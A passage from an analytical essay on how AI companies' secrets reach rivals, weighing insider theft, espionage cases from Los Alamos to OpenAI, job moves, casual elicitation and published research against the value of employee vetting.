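No public evidence so far shows that the recordings reached a rival. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the original complaint did not establish that anyone passed information to a foreign government, or that the Saudi government directed the engineer. Prosecutors now say he uploaded some recordings to a file-sharing service, but people also use such services to store their own files. His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no worse motive, and deny that he has special or covert ties to the Saudi government.

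On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, saying there was "no spy story" in the case at that point. The next day prosecutors moved to return him to custody, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reported that a judge would hear their arguments on 3 December. His trial is due to begin on 20 January, though the defence wants a delay. Even if a jury accepts the whole accusation, it was a routine check of a meeting room that exposed him.

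An earlier Saudi case did end in a conviction. In 2019 prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of collecting private information about critics of the Saudi government, which allegedly rewarded those involved with hundreds of thousands of dollars and a luxury watch. According to FOX59's *Two former Twitter employees accused of spying for Saudi Arabia* (2019), Twitter said at the time that it restricted such information to "trained and vetted employees". Twitter did not explain what the vetting involved, so the case is weak evidence against thorough checks. A jury found one of the two, Ahmad Abouammo, guilty in 2022. He was an American citizen, so a company that investigated only its foreign staff would have missed him.

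### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall at Los Alamos

For a theft that certainly reached a capable rival, we have to go back to Los Alamos, the wartime American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Two physicists there, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, each gave the Soviet Union information about the plutonium bomb without knowing about the other.

Fuchs had joined the Communist Party as a student in Germany and fled to Britain in 1933. He began work on the British bomb project in 1941 and offered his services to Soviet intelligence later that year, so he was already an experienced agent when he reached Los Alamos in August 1944. A check at entry has its best chance against this kind of insider. A German consul had told the British police in the 1930s that Fuchs was a communist. The security service, MI5, had the report on file but gave it little weight because it came from the Nazi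 government. The Americans then accepted a British assurance that he was reliable and did not investigate him thoroughly.

A stricter vetter could therefore have stopped Fuchs. But a rule strict enough to exclude everyone with communist connections would also have excluded J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, whose wife and brother had been party members. Army security officers opposed clearing him, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, overruled them in 1943 because he thought Oppenheimer essential. Oppenheimer did not betray the project, and turning him away might have delayed it badly. Anyone who argues that vetting should have caught Fuchs must also count the loyal scientists the same standard would have excluded.

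Hall was much harder to detect. He was an eighteen-year-old Harvard physics student when he arrived in January 1944, with left-wing friends and hardly any past to investigate. In October, on leave in New York, he approached the Soviets himself. He said decades later that an American monopoly on nuclear weapons had worried him. No recruiter had cultivated him and he did not need the money, so a check on his contacts and finances that summer would have found nothing.

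The Soviets tested their first bomb, a close copy of the American plutonium design, in August 1949, about four years after the first American test. David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved them one or two years. If so, spies cut the American lead by between a fifth and a third, from five or six years to about four. The estimate is an informed judgement about what would have happened without spying, and Holloway also stresses that the Soviets were short of uranium, which stolen documents could not supply. Still, a year or two is long compared with the shelf life of most algorithmic insights.

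The case also shows why catching one spy may not be enough. A third man at Los Alamos, the machinist David Greenglass, also passed on sketches. If a check had an independent 80% chance of stopping each of the three, the chance of stopping them all would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%, so some account of the design would still have escaped nearly half the time. This overstates how easily one spy could replace another, because Fuchs supplied much fuller information than Greenglass. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would have known the general idea but would have had much more work to do.

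| Person | Recruited before or after joining? | What would a background check have shown? | What did he take? | Did it reach a rival who could use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linwei Ding, Google (theft convictions under appeal) | No sign of a recruiter; he began copying about three years after joining | Nine years of study and work in the US; no reported warning sign | Files on AI chips, networking and supercomputer software | He used it to promote a start-up in China; no public proof of a working product |
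| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI (pleaded not guilty) | Nobody has established that anyone recruited him to spy | Strong career, no criminal record, ties to Saudi Arabia | Allegedly, recordings of executive meetings and a photograph of a term sheet | No public evidence that it did |
| Klaus Fuchs, Los Alamos | Volunteered after joining the British project, but before reaching Los Alamos | A communist past, which MI5 had on file | Detailed written accounts of the plutonium bomb | Yes, the Soviet Union |
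| Theodore Hall, Los Alamos | Volunteered about nine months after arriving | A student with left-wing friends and almost no history | Information on the same bomb design | Yes, the Soviet Union |

A background check had a realistic chance of stopping only Fuchs. It would probably have let in Ding and Hall, who were also disloyal.

### What theft can deliver that talk cannot

The number of thieves that vetting misses matters because a thief can take things that a talkative researcher could not pass on even if she wanted to. The most obvious is complete code. Another is the set of configuration files for a training run, which fix such things as how quickly the model's numbers change, how much of each kind of data is used, and how the work is divided among the chips. A developer may have found the right values only through many expensive trials. In conversation, a researcher might mention two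 or three that surprised her, and she would probably not remember all of them correctly.

Internal documents can also record what failed. A rival who hears that a company got a method to work still has to find a working version, and may repeat most of the company's mistakes. The experiment reports would let the rival avoid them. People rarely share this kind of knowledge in conversation or published papers, and it may be as useful as the successful recipe.

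Andrew Grotto, a former White House cybersecurity official, told Axios that thieves can use stolen AI secrets quickly because the secrets consist of code, whereas someone who steals a chip design still has to build the chip. This seems right for post-training and inference methods. It applies less well to Ding's files, which were largely about hardware and the software that runs on it. They would be of little use without a very large number of suitable chips. Files can also be hard to use without the people who wrote them. Code may depend on other internal software the thief didn't take, and settings chosen for one company's chips and data may work poorly with another's.

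In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson made one of the few attempts to measure how much theft benefits the recipient. They used the surviving database in which East Germany's foreign intelligence service logged the information its informants sent back, and sorted the economic and technical material from 1970 to 1989 by industry. For each industry, they calculated the gap between West and East Germany in total factor productivity, which measures how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They then tested whether the gap narrowed more after East Germany had received more information about an industry, controlling for differences between industries and for other ways technology could have crossed the border.

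The gap did narrow more. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that, without industrial espionage, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger. East Germany still stayed well behind, so theft did not make up for the failings of its economy, but this is a substantial effect for an intelligence service to have on a whole country's industrial productivity.

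Most of East Germany's gain came from relatively few pieces of high-quality information, so a single well-chosen theft may be worth more than a large amount of gossip. The gains were also greater in industries where East Germany was already closer to West Germany technologically, presumably because engineers there could understand and use what they received. A leading Chinese AI company is more like those industries than like one that is far behind.

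The East German estimate should be applied to AI with caution. East Germany may have directed its informants to industries where it was planning to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson's result held up in a wide range of alternative tests, but statistical controls cannot rule this out completely. A bigger difference is that East German engineers had few lawful ways to learn from the West. They faced export embargoes, and they could not hire West German staff or download their work. Chinese AI companies can read papers, study released models and recruit people who have worked abroad. If rivals can learn a lot without stealing, theft should add less, and the East German estimate would be too high for AI. But a private company under competitive pressure may make better use of a stolen method than a state factory did. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for AI, so it is hard to know which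 difference matters more.

### Theft with no disloyal insider

Thieves can also get code and documents without help from any employee. An outsider broke into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, and security firms reported breaking into two leading AI companies in 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. Hacktron AI said that in July three of its researchers used an Anthropic AI model to get into several OpenAI employees' accounts. From there they reached some internal systems, including the repository that holds most of OpenAI's code. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic's messaging channels, where employees discussed sensitive details of models.

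The companies describe these intrusions as less serious. OpenAI says the shared repository contains neither all its code nor the critical details of its models, and that it has taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. An Anthropic spokesperson said the data accessed included some business contacts and basic account records, without confirming or denying the claim about model details. Both intruders were security firms that announced what they had done, and no rival developer is reported to have received anything. But a foreign intelligence service with the same access would have had no reason to announce it.

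Vetting does not prevent this kind of theft. The OpenAI employees whose accounts Hacktron entered had not betrayed anyone, and even the most thorough investigation of their debts, relatives and travel would not have made the accounts harder to enter. How much an intruder can take depends on how well the company secures its systems and how much each account can access. OpenAI's shared repository used to have some protection because it was so large and confusing, but people familiar with it told Reuters that AI agents can now search through that amount of material. A spy may therefore no longer need an insider to tell him where to look, and if vetting makes insiders harder to recruit, he has another reason to try intrusion instead.

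OpenAI seems to have recognised the problem. In August, according to one of Reuters' sources, it moved a quarter of its production engineers to improving its security infrastructure. That is expensive, but it protects against intruders whom screening would not stop.

### The thefts nobody found

The cases above are not a sound basis for estimating how common theft is. After Alfozan's arrest, Randy Watt, who runs security assessments through his firm, said, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. He may be right that others exist, but he offered no evidence for the number, and his firm sells protection against them. Some of the public accusations may also not involve theft. Companies sometimes sue over files that departing staff allegedly took to a competitor. A judge dismissed one such case after finding that xAI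 had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used its secrets, according to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*.

Known thieves, like known spies, are probably the clumsier ones. Ding moved files from Google's network into an account in his own name and promoted a start-up that competed with his employer's work. A researcher who memorised a few lines of pseudocode and repeated them to a foreign contact would leave no uploads to trace, and the company might never learn of the theft. If a rival then released a better model, its engineers would presumably say they had found the method themselves, and such claims are often true. So thefts of short algorithmic secrets are the most likely to be missing from the record, and thefts of large document collections are probably overrepresented.

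Hall was nearly missing too. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet messages, and the FBI questioned him in 1951. The government never charged him, because he did not confess and it was unwilling to reveal in court that it could read the messages. The public learned what he had done only in the 1990s. A study of atomic espionage based only on trials would have included Fuchs and Greenglass but missed Hall, leaving Fuchs as the only known disloyal physicist at Los Alamos.

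Glitz and Meyersson avoided much of this problem by working from East Germany's own records, which included material from informants West Germany had not caught. Those records became available only because the state collapsed. Researchers have no comparable archive for AI, so they cannot tell whether Ding is a typical thief or just one who was easy to catch.

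## Job moves and conversations

Ding's file uploads left a trail, but a researcher who joins a competitor with only what she remembers leaves none and has probably done nothing wrong. California does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to work for a competitor, so she can start her new job the following week. Her old employer's loss depends on how much she can do without the files.

### What a researcher takes without taking a file

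Much of what an engineer takes to a new job is knowing how to react when something goes wrong. While a model trains, engineers watch its loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicts its training data. The loss should fall, but sometimes it jumps. The cause might be a corrupt batch of text, a faulty chip, a rounding error, or too high a learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step changes the model. An engineer who has dealt with many of these jumps has a good idea what to check first, and whether to wait for the loss to recover or go back to a saved copy of the model and skip some of the data. She also knows which settings need care and which she can leave alone. She may never have written any of this down, and she would probably leave out much of it if asked to list the rules.

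She also remembers what failed, as a stolen set of experiment reports would show. Suppose a rival team has twenty plausible ways to solve a problem, only one of them works, and each takes two weeks to test. If the team tries them in random order, it will need 10.5 tests on average, or 21 weeks. If it hires someone who remembers that fifteen of the twenty failed at her old company, only five are left, and the average falls to three tests, or six weeks.

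She has saved her new employer fifteen weeks without revealing what worked. Her confidentiality agreement may well cover the list of failures, but her old employer would struggle to show that she had used it, because she only has to look unenthusiastic when a colleague suggests one of the fifteen failed ideas. She might do this without noticing, and so, probably, would a researcher who had passed the strictest background check.

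### Lasers, sapphires and bombs

The best evidence that know-how travels with people comes from sociologists who followed particular techniques from one laboratory to another. Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in early 1968, kept it secret for two years, then published papers, spoke at conferences and received visitors from all over the world. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built the laser or were trying to. He interviewed staff there and, later, at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He could easily judge whether a laboratory had succeeded by whether its laser worked.

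Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished drafts and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, phone calls or a transfer of staff. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how between laboratories, and four of them involved somebody moving for a long period.

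He explained one of the difficulties decades later in a *Physics Today* Q&A. A circuit diagram shows which parts to connect, but not where to put them. People working from the diagram naturally stood a large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire between it and the top electrode too long for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode.

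Even the experts did not always know what mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that the electrodes needed very precise machining, which a British group found impossible. Another British group shaped its electrodes roughly with a file, an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that the British groups could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other. An expert who changes jobs may therefore pass on mistaken beliefs along with good advice, but she and her new colleagues can find the mistakes by working side by side.

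Sometimes the delay is much longer. Western physicists took about twenty years to repeat certain Russian measurements on sapphire, and Collins (2001) attributed part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar argument about the atomic bomb. Even with what Fuchs had given them, the Soviet designers took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to build it. Much of that time went on producing plutonium in a country devastated by war. But MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article about their research, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, argues that the designers also had to develop the practical skills afresh.

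Britain's experience suggests that getting the people isn't enough. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, and Britain began by trying to copy it, but its project took longer than the original and led to a significantly different design. One likely reason is that no small group could have known everything needed to build the bomb. In 1942 Oppenheimer thought that about six physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing one. Less than three years later, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, Los Alamos had a technical staff of about 3,000, and it gave its recruits narrow tasks.

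Yet one person could still make a large difference. The physicists at Los Alamos had trouble with implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, because their approach was too formal and mathematical. The British delegation included Geoffrey Taylor, who had immense experience of how fluids behave under such forces. Discussions with him reportedly gave the group most of the simple physical reasoning it needed.

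Tacit knowledge is probably less important in AI than in lasers and bombs, because a programmer can copy training code exactly and run it on the same kind of chip, with no wire lengths to get wrong. But the nuclear designers also had detailed computer programs, some up to a million lines long, and told MacKenzie that these still left out major pieces of the physics. They relied on judgement and test explosions. A large training run is similar in one respect, since it costs too much for engineers to learn by repeating it. So a rival who wants a cheap post-training method may need only a description, but one who wants to run a very large training project would gain much more from hiring people who have done it, probably several.

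### Moves between American companies

Leading AI companies often hire from one another. In the summer of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, was reportedly returning to OpenAI (Axios, *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*). She was the start-up's fourth co-founder to leave within a year. Meta spent heavily on recruiting researchers, but several soon left, some of them for OpenAI.

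These reports show that people with very valuable knowledge change companies, but not how often. Journalists write about Nobel laureates but seldom about the engineers who keep training runs going, who may know more that a competitor could use soon. Axios also reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. That is a large number from one company, but Apple also makes phones and computers, and many of the 400 may never have worked on AI.

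The reasons people give for moving would not concern an adjudicator. Some want shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before the companies go public, while others want more computing power or more say over what the company builds. Some fear that AI will soon automate much of their work and want to be paid well while they can. A financial background check looks for debts and unexplained wealth, but these people's wealth is easy to explain.

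Apple alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from job candidates. Such a tactic could work because an interviewer who uses a project's codename seems to know about the project already, so the candidate may feel free to discuss it. The candidate also wants the job and has reason to show what he has done. He need not intend harm to Apple, and he may not realise until later that he told the interviewer anything new.

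Accusations against the new employer are hard to sustain, as xAI found when a judge dismissed its case against OpenAI. This is even harder when a new hire carries the secret only in memory, since there may be no file to find on the new employer's computers.

The precautions lawyers recommend deal mainly with files. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, by Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises companies to watch valuable employees more closely when they sell shares, interview elsewhere or hint at resigning. When these people leave, the company should recover their devices, check its security logs and have them sign a sworn statement. Their new employer should have them certify that they are not bringing a former employer's secrets. This is good advice for catching someone like Ding, and a planned resignation is probably a better warning sign of file-copying than having relatives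 abroad. But an honest engineer can return every device and still remember why last year's training run failed. If she is very careful, she might refuse to work on the same problem for a while, but that depends more on her contract and her new manager than on whether anyone has checked her background.

It is also unclear how much a government should worry about these moves. Google loses something when OpenAI learns one of its methods, but the method is still in an American company. The indirect effect is more worrying. If 50 people at one company know a method, and job moves spread it to 50 people at each of two others, a foreign rival has 150 people to approach instead of 50. The rival can also target whichever of the three companies has the worst security.

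### Moves to China and the Gulf

Some senior researchers have left American companies for Chinese ones. Yonghui Wu, a long-serving Google researcher, went to ByteDance in early 2025 to lead research on its AI models. Shunyu Yao, formerly of OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent in December 2025. Two examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (2025), Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of about 200 people who had written papers for DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models surprised American developers in early 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, often a university, where they would have learned how to do research but not OpenAI's or Google's secrets. The figures are evidence against the idea that Chinese developers depend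 on people leaving American AI companies, though a few well-placed recruits could matter a great deal without changing the percentages much.

According to Mint, several Trump administration officials see the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. That allegation is about betrayal, but researchers can also take knowledge to China without betraying anyone. A researcher who goes home to Shanghai because her parents are old takes the same knowledge with her as one who goes home because a talent programme paid her to.

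The best-known Gulf case, the alleged Saudi approach to Alfozan, involved a job offer but no move. If he had simply accepted, he could have taken whatever he had learned in more than a year at OpenAI without needing a recorder. His contract would still have required him to keep OpenAI's secrets, but the company would have struggled to check from San Francisco whether he was doing so.

Vetting might reduce losses through emigration without detecting disloyalty. Adjudicators ask about parents, partners and property abroad, and people with such ties are presumably more likely to move back. Suppose five in a hundred researchers with close family in China will return within a few years. An employer that refuses all hundred prevents five departures but also turns away ninety-five people who would have stayed. Some of the people it refuses may then take their skills to a foreign rival sooner than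 they otherwise would.

### How quickly other industries lost their secrets

AI companies rarely know when a rival learned something, but economists have studied this in other industries. Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) surveyed 100 American firms in thirteen industries. It found that rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months on average, and that detailed information about how it worked generally got out within about a year.

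The routes varied by industry. In some, staff moved between firms, engineers had informal networks, and people exchanged information at professional meetings. In others, suppliers and customers passed information on, or rivals studied patents and took products apart. Some firms made little effort to keep their secrets, partly because they thought it would be futile.

If AI secrets also took a year to leak, stopping the thief in the earlier example, who delivered a secret after two months, would add about ten months to the developer's head start. But a year may be too long for AI, where people change jobs quickly and can discuss a new result online the same day. Mansfield's figure is also based on executives' estimates. And people who know how a process works may still be unable to run it, as the laser builders discovered. Finally, the figure is an average across all the routes, so it doesn't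 show how much of the leakage came from conversations and job moves.

Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut looked at job moves more directly in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999). They first compared later patents that cited important semiconductor patents with similar patents that did not. In some regions, above all Silicon Valley, the citing patents were more likely to come from the same region as the original, which suggests that knowledge spread more easily within those regions. Almeida and Kogut then used patent records to follow engineers from one firm to another, and found that these moves influenced how knowledge spread locally.

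Patents are public, so engineers anywhere can read them. Firms nearby still made more use of the ideas, which suggests that the people who moved brought something the documents lacked. This is mildly reassuring for a government worried about China, since most job moves are local and the know-how may stay local too. However, a patent citation is only a rough sign that knowledge has passed from one person to another, and much of what a firm learns from a new employee never appears in a patent.

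Engineers also share know-how without changing jobs. Eric von Hippel studied American steel minimills, which make steel from scrap, in *Cooperation between Rivals* (1987). He found that engineers at nearly all the firms he studied routinely gave technical help to other mills, including direct competitors. An engineer with a problem he could not solve would phone someone he had met at a conference. The other engineer would usually help if he judged that the answer wasn't vital to his own firm, and he would expect help in return.

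Von Hippel argued that the trade could benefit both firms, because each gave up a small advantage and got back something it needed. The engineers were loyal and considered what their employer could safely give away, though they must sometimes have judged wrongly. A clear list of what the firm considered vital might have improved their judgement, but a background check would not have.

### Conversations and elicitation

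AI researchers know many of the same people, and many once shared an office or a supervisor. Security experts worry about what these researchers tell one another. For a RAND study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked 20 experts how feasible various methods of obtaining algorithmic insights were for attackers of different abilities. Half of the experts attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other half took part separately. The final list contains 44 methods, from hacking to armed break-in. The experts consistently gave the highest priority to human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people instead of machines. They also stressed that employees may inadvertently reveal secrets in casual conversation, in conference talks and at social events.

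The experts considered it feasible for even the weakest class of attacker, an amateur with a few days and at most $1,000, to exploit former employees. This is plausible, since a competitor needs no technical ability to talk to someone over lunch.

The workshop collected judgements about what could happen and did not count actual leaks. Only one of the 20 participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, while three specialised in human intelligence attacks and most of the others in some branch of security. Security specialists know a great deal about how spies work, but less about how much one researcher can learn from another in casual conversation. The published report refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalisation, so readers cannot tell how far human intelligence was ahead of the alternatives.

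The ranking is also hard to use as evidence for Premise 2, the claim that most know-how reaches rivals without disloyalty, because RAND's human intelligence category combines bribery, extortion, seduction and planted job candidates with elicitation and former employees. Vetting is meant to counter bribery and planted candidates, but it does little against elicitation. Even if every expert in the workshop is right that people are the main weakness, the ranking doesn't show whether disloyal people or talkative ones do more damage.

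Elicitation works because a skilled questioner can exploit the habits of ordinary conversation. People like to correct mistakes, for example. A stranger at a conference might remark that a company's latest model obviously needed twice as much data as the one before. A researcher who knows it needed less may say so before considering whether that is confidential. The stranger can then offer a small secret, real or invented, and she may feel rude giving nothing back. Each answer may reveal little, but if five colleagues each correct a different mistake, the stranger may be able to combine their answers to learn something none of them would have told him.

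AI researchers may be especially easy to approach in this way. Their field grew out of universities, where people routinely explain their work to strangers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that researchers may not recognise which technical details their employer wants to protect. What counts as secret also changes, so a method that a researcher could have described freely in 2021 might be a company secret now.

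AI companies have begun to warn their staff about spying. Mint reports that OpenAI tells employees that outsiders may offer them money, listen to them in cafés or try to seduce them. OpenAI asks them not to wear the company's logo outside the office, to use screen filters on public transport and to wipe whiteboards after use, in case kitchen or cleaning staff are working for someone else. One of its training stories is about an American diplomat in Russia. Foreign spies sent a blond woman with champagne to his hotel room, then a red-haired woman when he declined, and then a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings.

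Warnings like these might make people more careful with strangers. They seem less likely to affect what a researcher tells a former colleague she has known for ten years who now works for a competitor. Since he is not a spy, she would feel ridiculous treating him as one.

Background checks have a similar weakness, because investigators ask mostly about relatives, partners and close friends. In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that new ideas often travel between groups through people who barely know each other. Close friends tend to know the same people and hear the same things, whereas an acquaintance may be the only link between two groups. Collins used this argument to explain why surveys of scientists can miss how ideas spread. He also quoted a physicist who said that people forget within six months who gave them an idea. A company has little chance of tracing a leak if the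 person who benefited from it cannot remember where the idea came from.

Not every conversation gives a secret away. Almost all the laser builders told Collins that anybody could come and look round, but many held things back. They commonly answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, which worked because the visitor did not know what to ask. Von Hippel's engineers also kept back what they thought vital. Loyal people can therefore learn to talk without giving away anything important, provided they know what is important. But the laser builders had an advantage over AI researchers, because a visitor who missed one detail went home and built a laser that didn't work. An AI researcher whose secret is a short training trick may give all of it away in a single unguarded sentence.

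### How many people could let it slip

The danger from talk also depends on how many people know secrets. According to the Reuters report that NDTV carried in November 2026, OpenAI gave staff wide access to its code and had in the past kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-sharing service, and Slack, its messaging system. Some employees had worried about this since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They told the company's leaders, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic.

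OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It says it has restricted access to sensitive work. If so, the wide access may apply mainly to less valuable methods. OpenAI and Anthropic also had reasons to be open, because openness helps them recruit and researchers who can see each other's work are more likely to have good ideas. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security."

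A rough calculation shows what wide access does. Suppose that everyone who knows a certain secret has a 0.5% chance each year of letting it slip in a way that reaches a particular rival, and that one person's slips have nothing to do with another's. The chance that at least one of *n* people does so within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.005)^*n*.

The chance of a slip is 14% if 30 people know the secret and 78% if 300 do. If vetting turned away a tenth of the 300 and they were no more talkative than the rest, the chance would fall only to 74%. The people turned away might well be more careless than average, since adjudicators look at how applicants have handled confidential information. But they would have to account for nine-tenths of the expected slips for vetting to reduce the chance as much as cutting the number who know from 300 to 30.

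The 0.5% is invented, and real slips are not independent, because members of one careless team can all talk at the same party. More people are able to look at a secret than have looked at it and understood it. AI is narrowing that gap, because an employee curious about another team's project can now ask an internal AI tool for a summary. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such a tool may reveal information to people without permission to see it. Someone who has passed every check may ask for a summary out of ordinary interest in his colleagues' work, and then mention it to a friend at dinner.

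## Papers, released models and independent rediscovery

Even if every researcher kept quiet, a developer would still lose secrets to rivals who read papers, study its products or do the same research themselves. Premise 3 of the argument against relying on vetting depends on how quickly rivals learn secrets in these ways. How much the developer has to lose also matters, because even perfect security protects very little if rivals already know nearly everything that makes a model good.

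### How much of a model's performance comes from secrets

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure this. They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, including the computing power used to train each one and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted an equation of this form:

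logit(score) = constant + *b* × log(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder.

The logit stretches the scores near 0% and 100% so a straight line can fit them. The period effect captures what the whole field learned over time. The developer effect, which Mertens and colleagues call secret sauce, shows how much better one company's models score than their computing power and date would predict. The remainder is specific to each model.

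They found that secret sauce, meaning developer-specific techniques, exists. Developer effects explained between 14% and 34% of the differences in performance, depending on which models they included. But secret sauce mattered much less for the best models. Between the first period and the last, the top score rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5), while the computing power behind the top model grew nearly 5,000-fold, more than enough to account for the improvement. Secret sauce made more difference to small models. Among major developers, the computing power needed to reach a score of 15% fell by a factor of 50, and developer-specific and shared techniques contributed about equally to that fall.

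These results are weakest for the companies whose secrets people worry about most. The estimated developer effect for OpenAI implies that it gets about ten times as much out of a chip as a small developer does, but the range within one standard error runs from 1.4 times to nearly 80. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are similarly imprecise. These companies don't publish how much computing power they use, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside guesses for their models, though the main conclusions held up when they left those models out.

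Some of the secret sauce may also come from other models. Mertens and colleagues count the use of a larger "teacher" model as part of a developer's technique. Their most efficient model at the 15% threshold was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and retraining it. The computing power the study lists for it seems to cover only the retraining. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they had no data on the computing power such models use while reasoning. The study therefore doesn't cover the methods behind reasoning models, which were the most famous algorithmic secret of the period.

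In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined which inventions produced the field's progress. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, which is the threefold annual gain that RAND reports. They removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to reach the same result. Most components saved less than half the computing power. All the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, gave a combined gain of only 7.9 times.

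They then trained both designs at several sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to transformers made training about 350 times more efficient. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data, improved efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. They also did not look at anything invented after 2023.

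Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published Chinchilla scaling in 2022. If Gundlach and colleagues are roughly right, these were the two most valuable insights of the decade, and rivals could read about them for free. But academics can only test techniques they have heard of, so a study like theirs will tend to miss any that labs have kept secret.

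It may also have missed improvements in data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the progress from replacing GPT-2's training recipe with a modern one to the progress from replacing a 2019 collection of web pages with a modern, carefully filtered one. Better data engineering accounts for most of the progress between 2019 and 2024, on what they call a naive interpretation of the result. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that data quality may explain most of the gains that people attribute to algorithms, and warns that relaxing some common assumptions changes certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. Even developers who publish a great deal tend to keep their data mixes secret.

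### A fortune in a few lines

Dario Amodei's claim that some secrets are worth $100 million and take up only a few lines of code could be true even if computing power explains most frontier performance, as the finding above suggests. In the same conversation, CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he talked about models that cost a billion dollars or more to train. A trick that saves a tenth of the computing power in a billion-dollar run is worth $100 million to its owner, but in the equation above it would barely change the model's score. A company could therefore have good commercial reasons to guard such a trick even though its loss would matter little to a government. The theft of twenty of them by a rival might matter more, although Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements often add up to less than one would expect from testing them separately.

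In *How useful is the information you get*, Buck, an AI safety researcher who works outside the frontier companies, argues that insiders know few decisive technical secrets. He guesses that working inside a company would help him about as much as seeing all the semi-public information from 2.5 months in the future, and the company staff he asked gave similar answers. However, he was asking how useful the information would be for making AI safe. A competitor would value different things, such as a detail of the training code that might be useless to a safety researcher but save a rival engineer a month of work.

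Buck's examples are more useful here than his number. He says people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla result when DeepMind published it. He doesn't explain how they knew, so some of them may have been told about it rather than worked it out themselves. Either way, at least three companies had one of the decade's most important insights before outsiders could read about it. He has also heard that OpenAI, while guarding its work on reasoning, wrongly assumed that the other companies already knew about it. A company that can't tell what its competitors already know will find it hard to decide whom to vet for access to its secrets.

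One reader disagrees with him in a reply to the essay, and believes that companies have kept many trade secrets from the public and that much more know-how flows between the laboratories than from the laboratories to developers of open models. If so, a company in Hangzhou can be unaware of a method that is common knowledge in San Francisco. Premise 3 might then be true of American competitors but false of the Chinese ones that governments are worried about.

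### What companies publish

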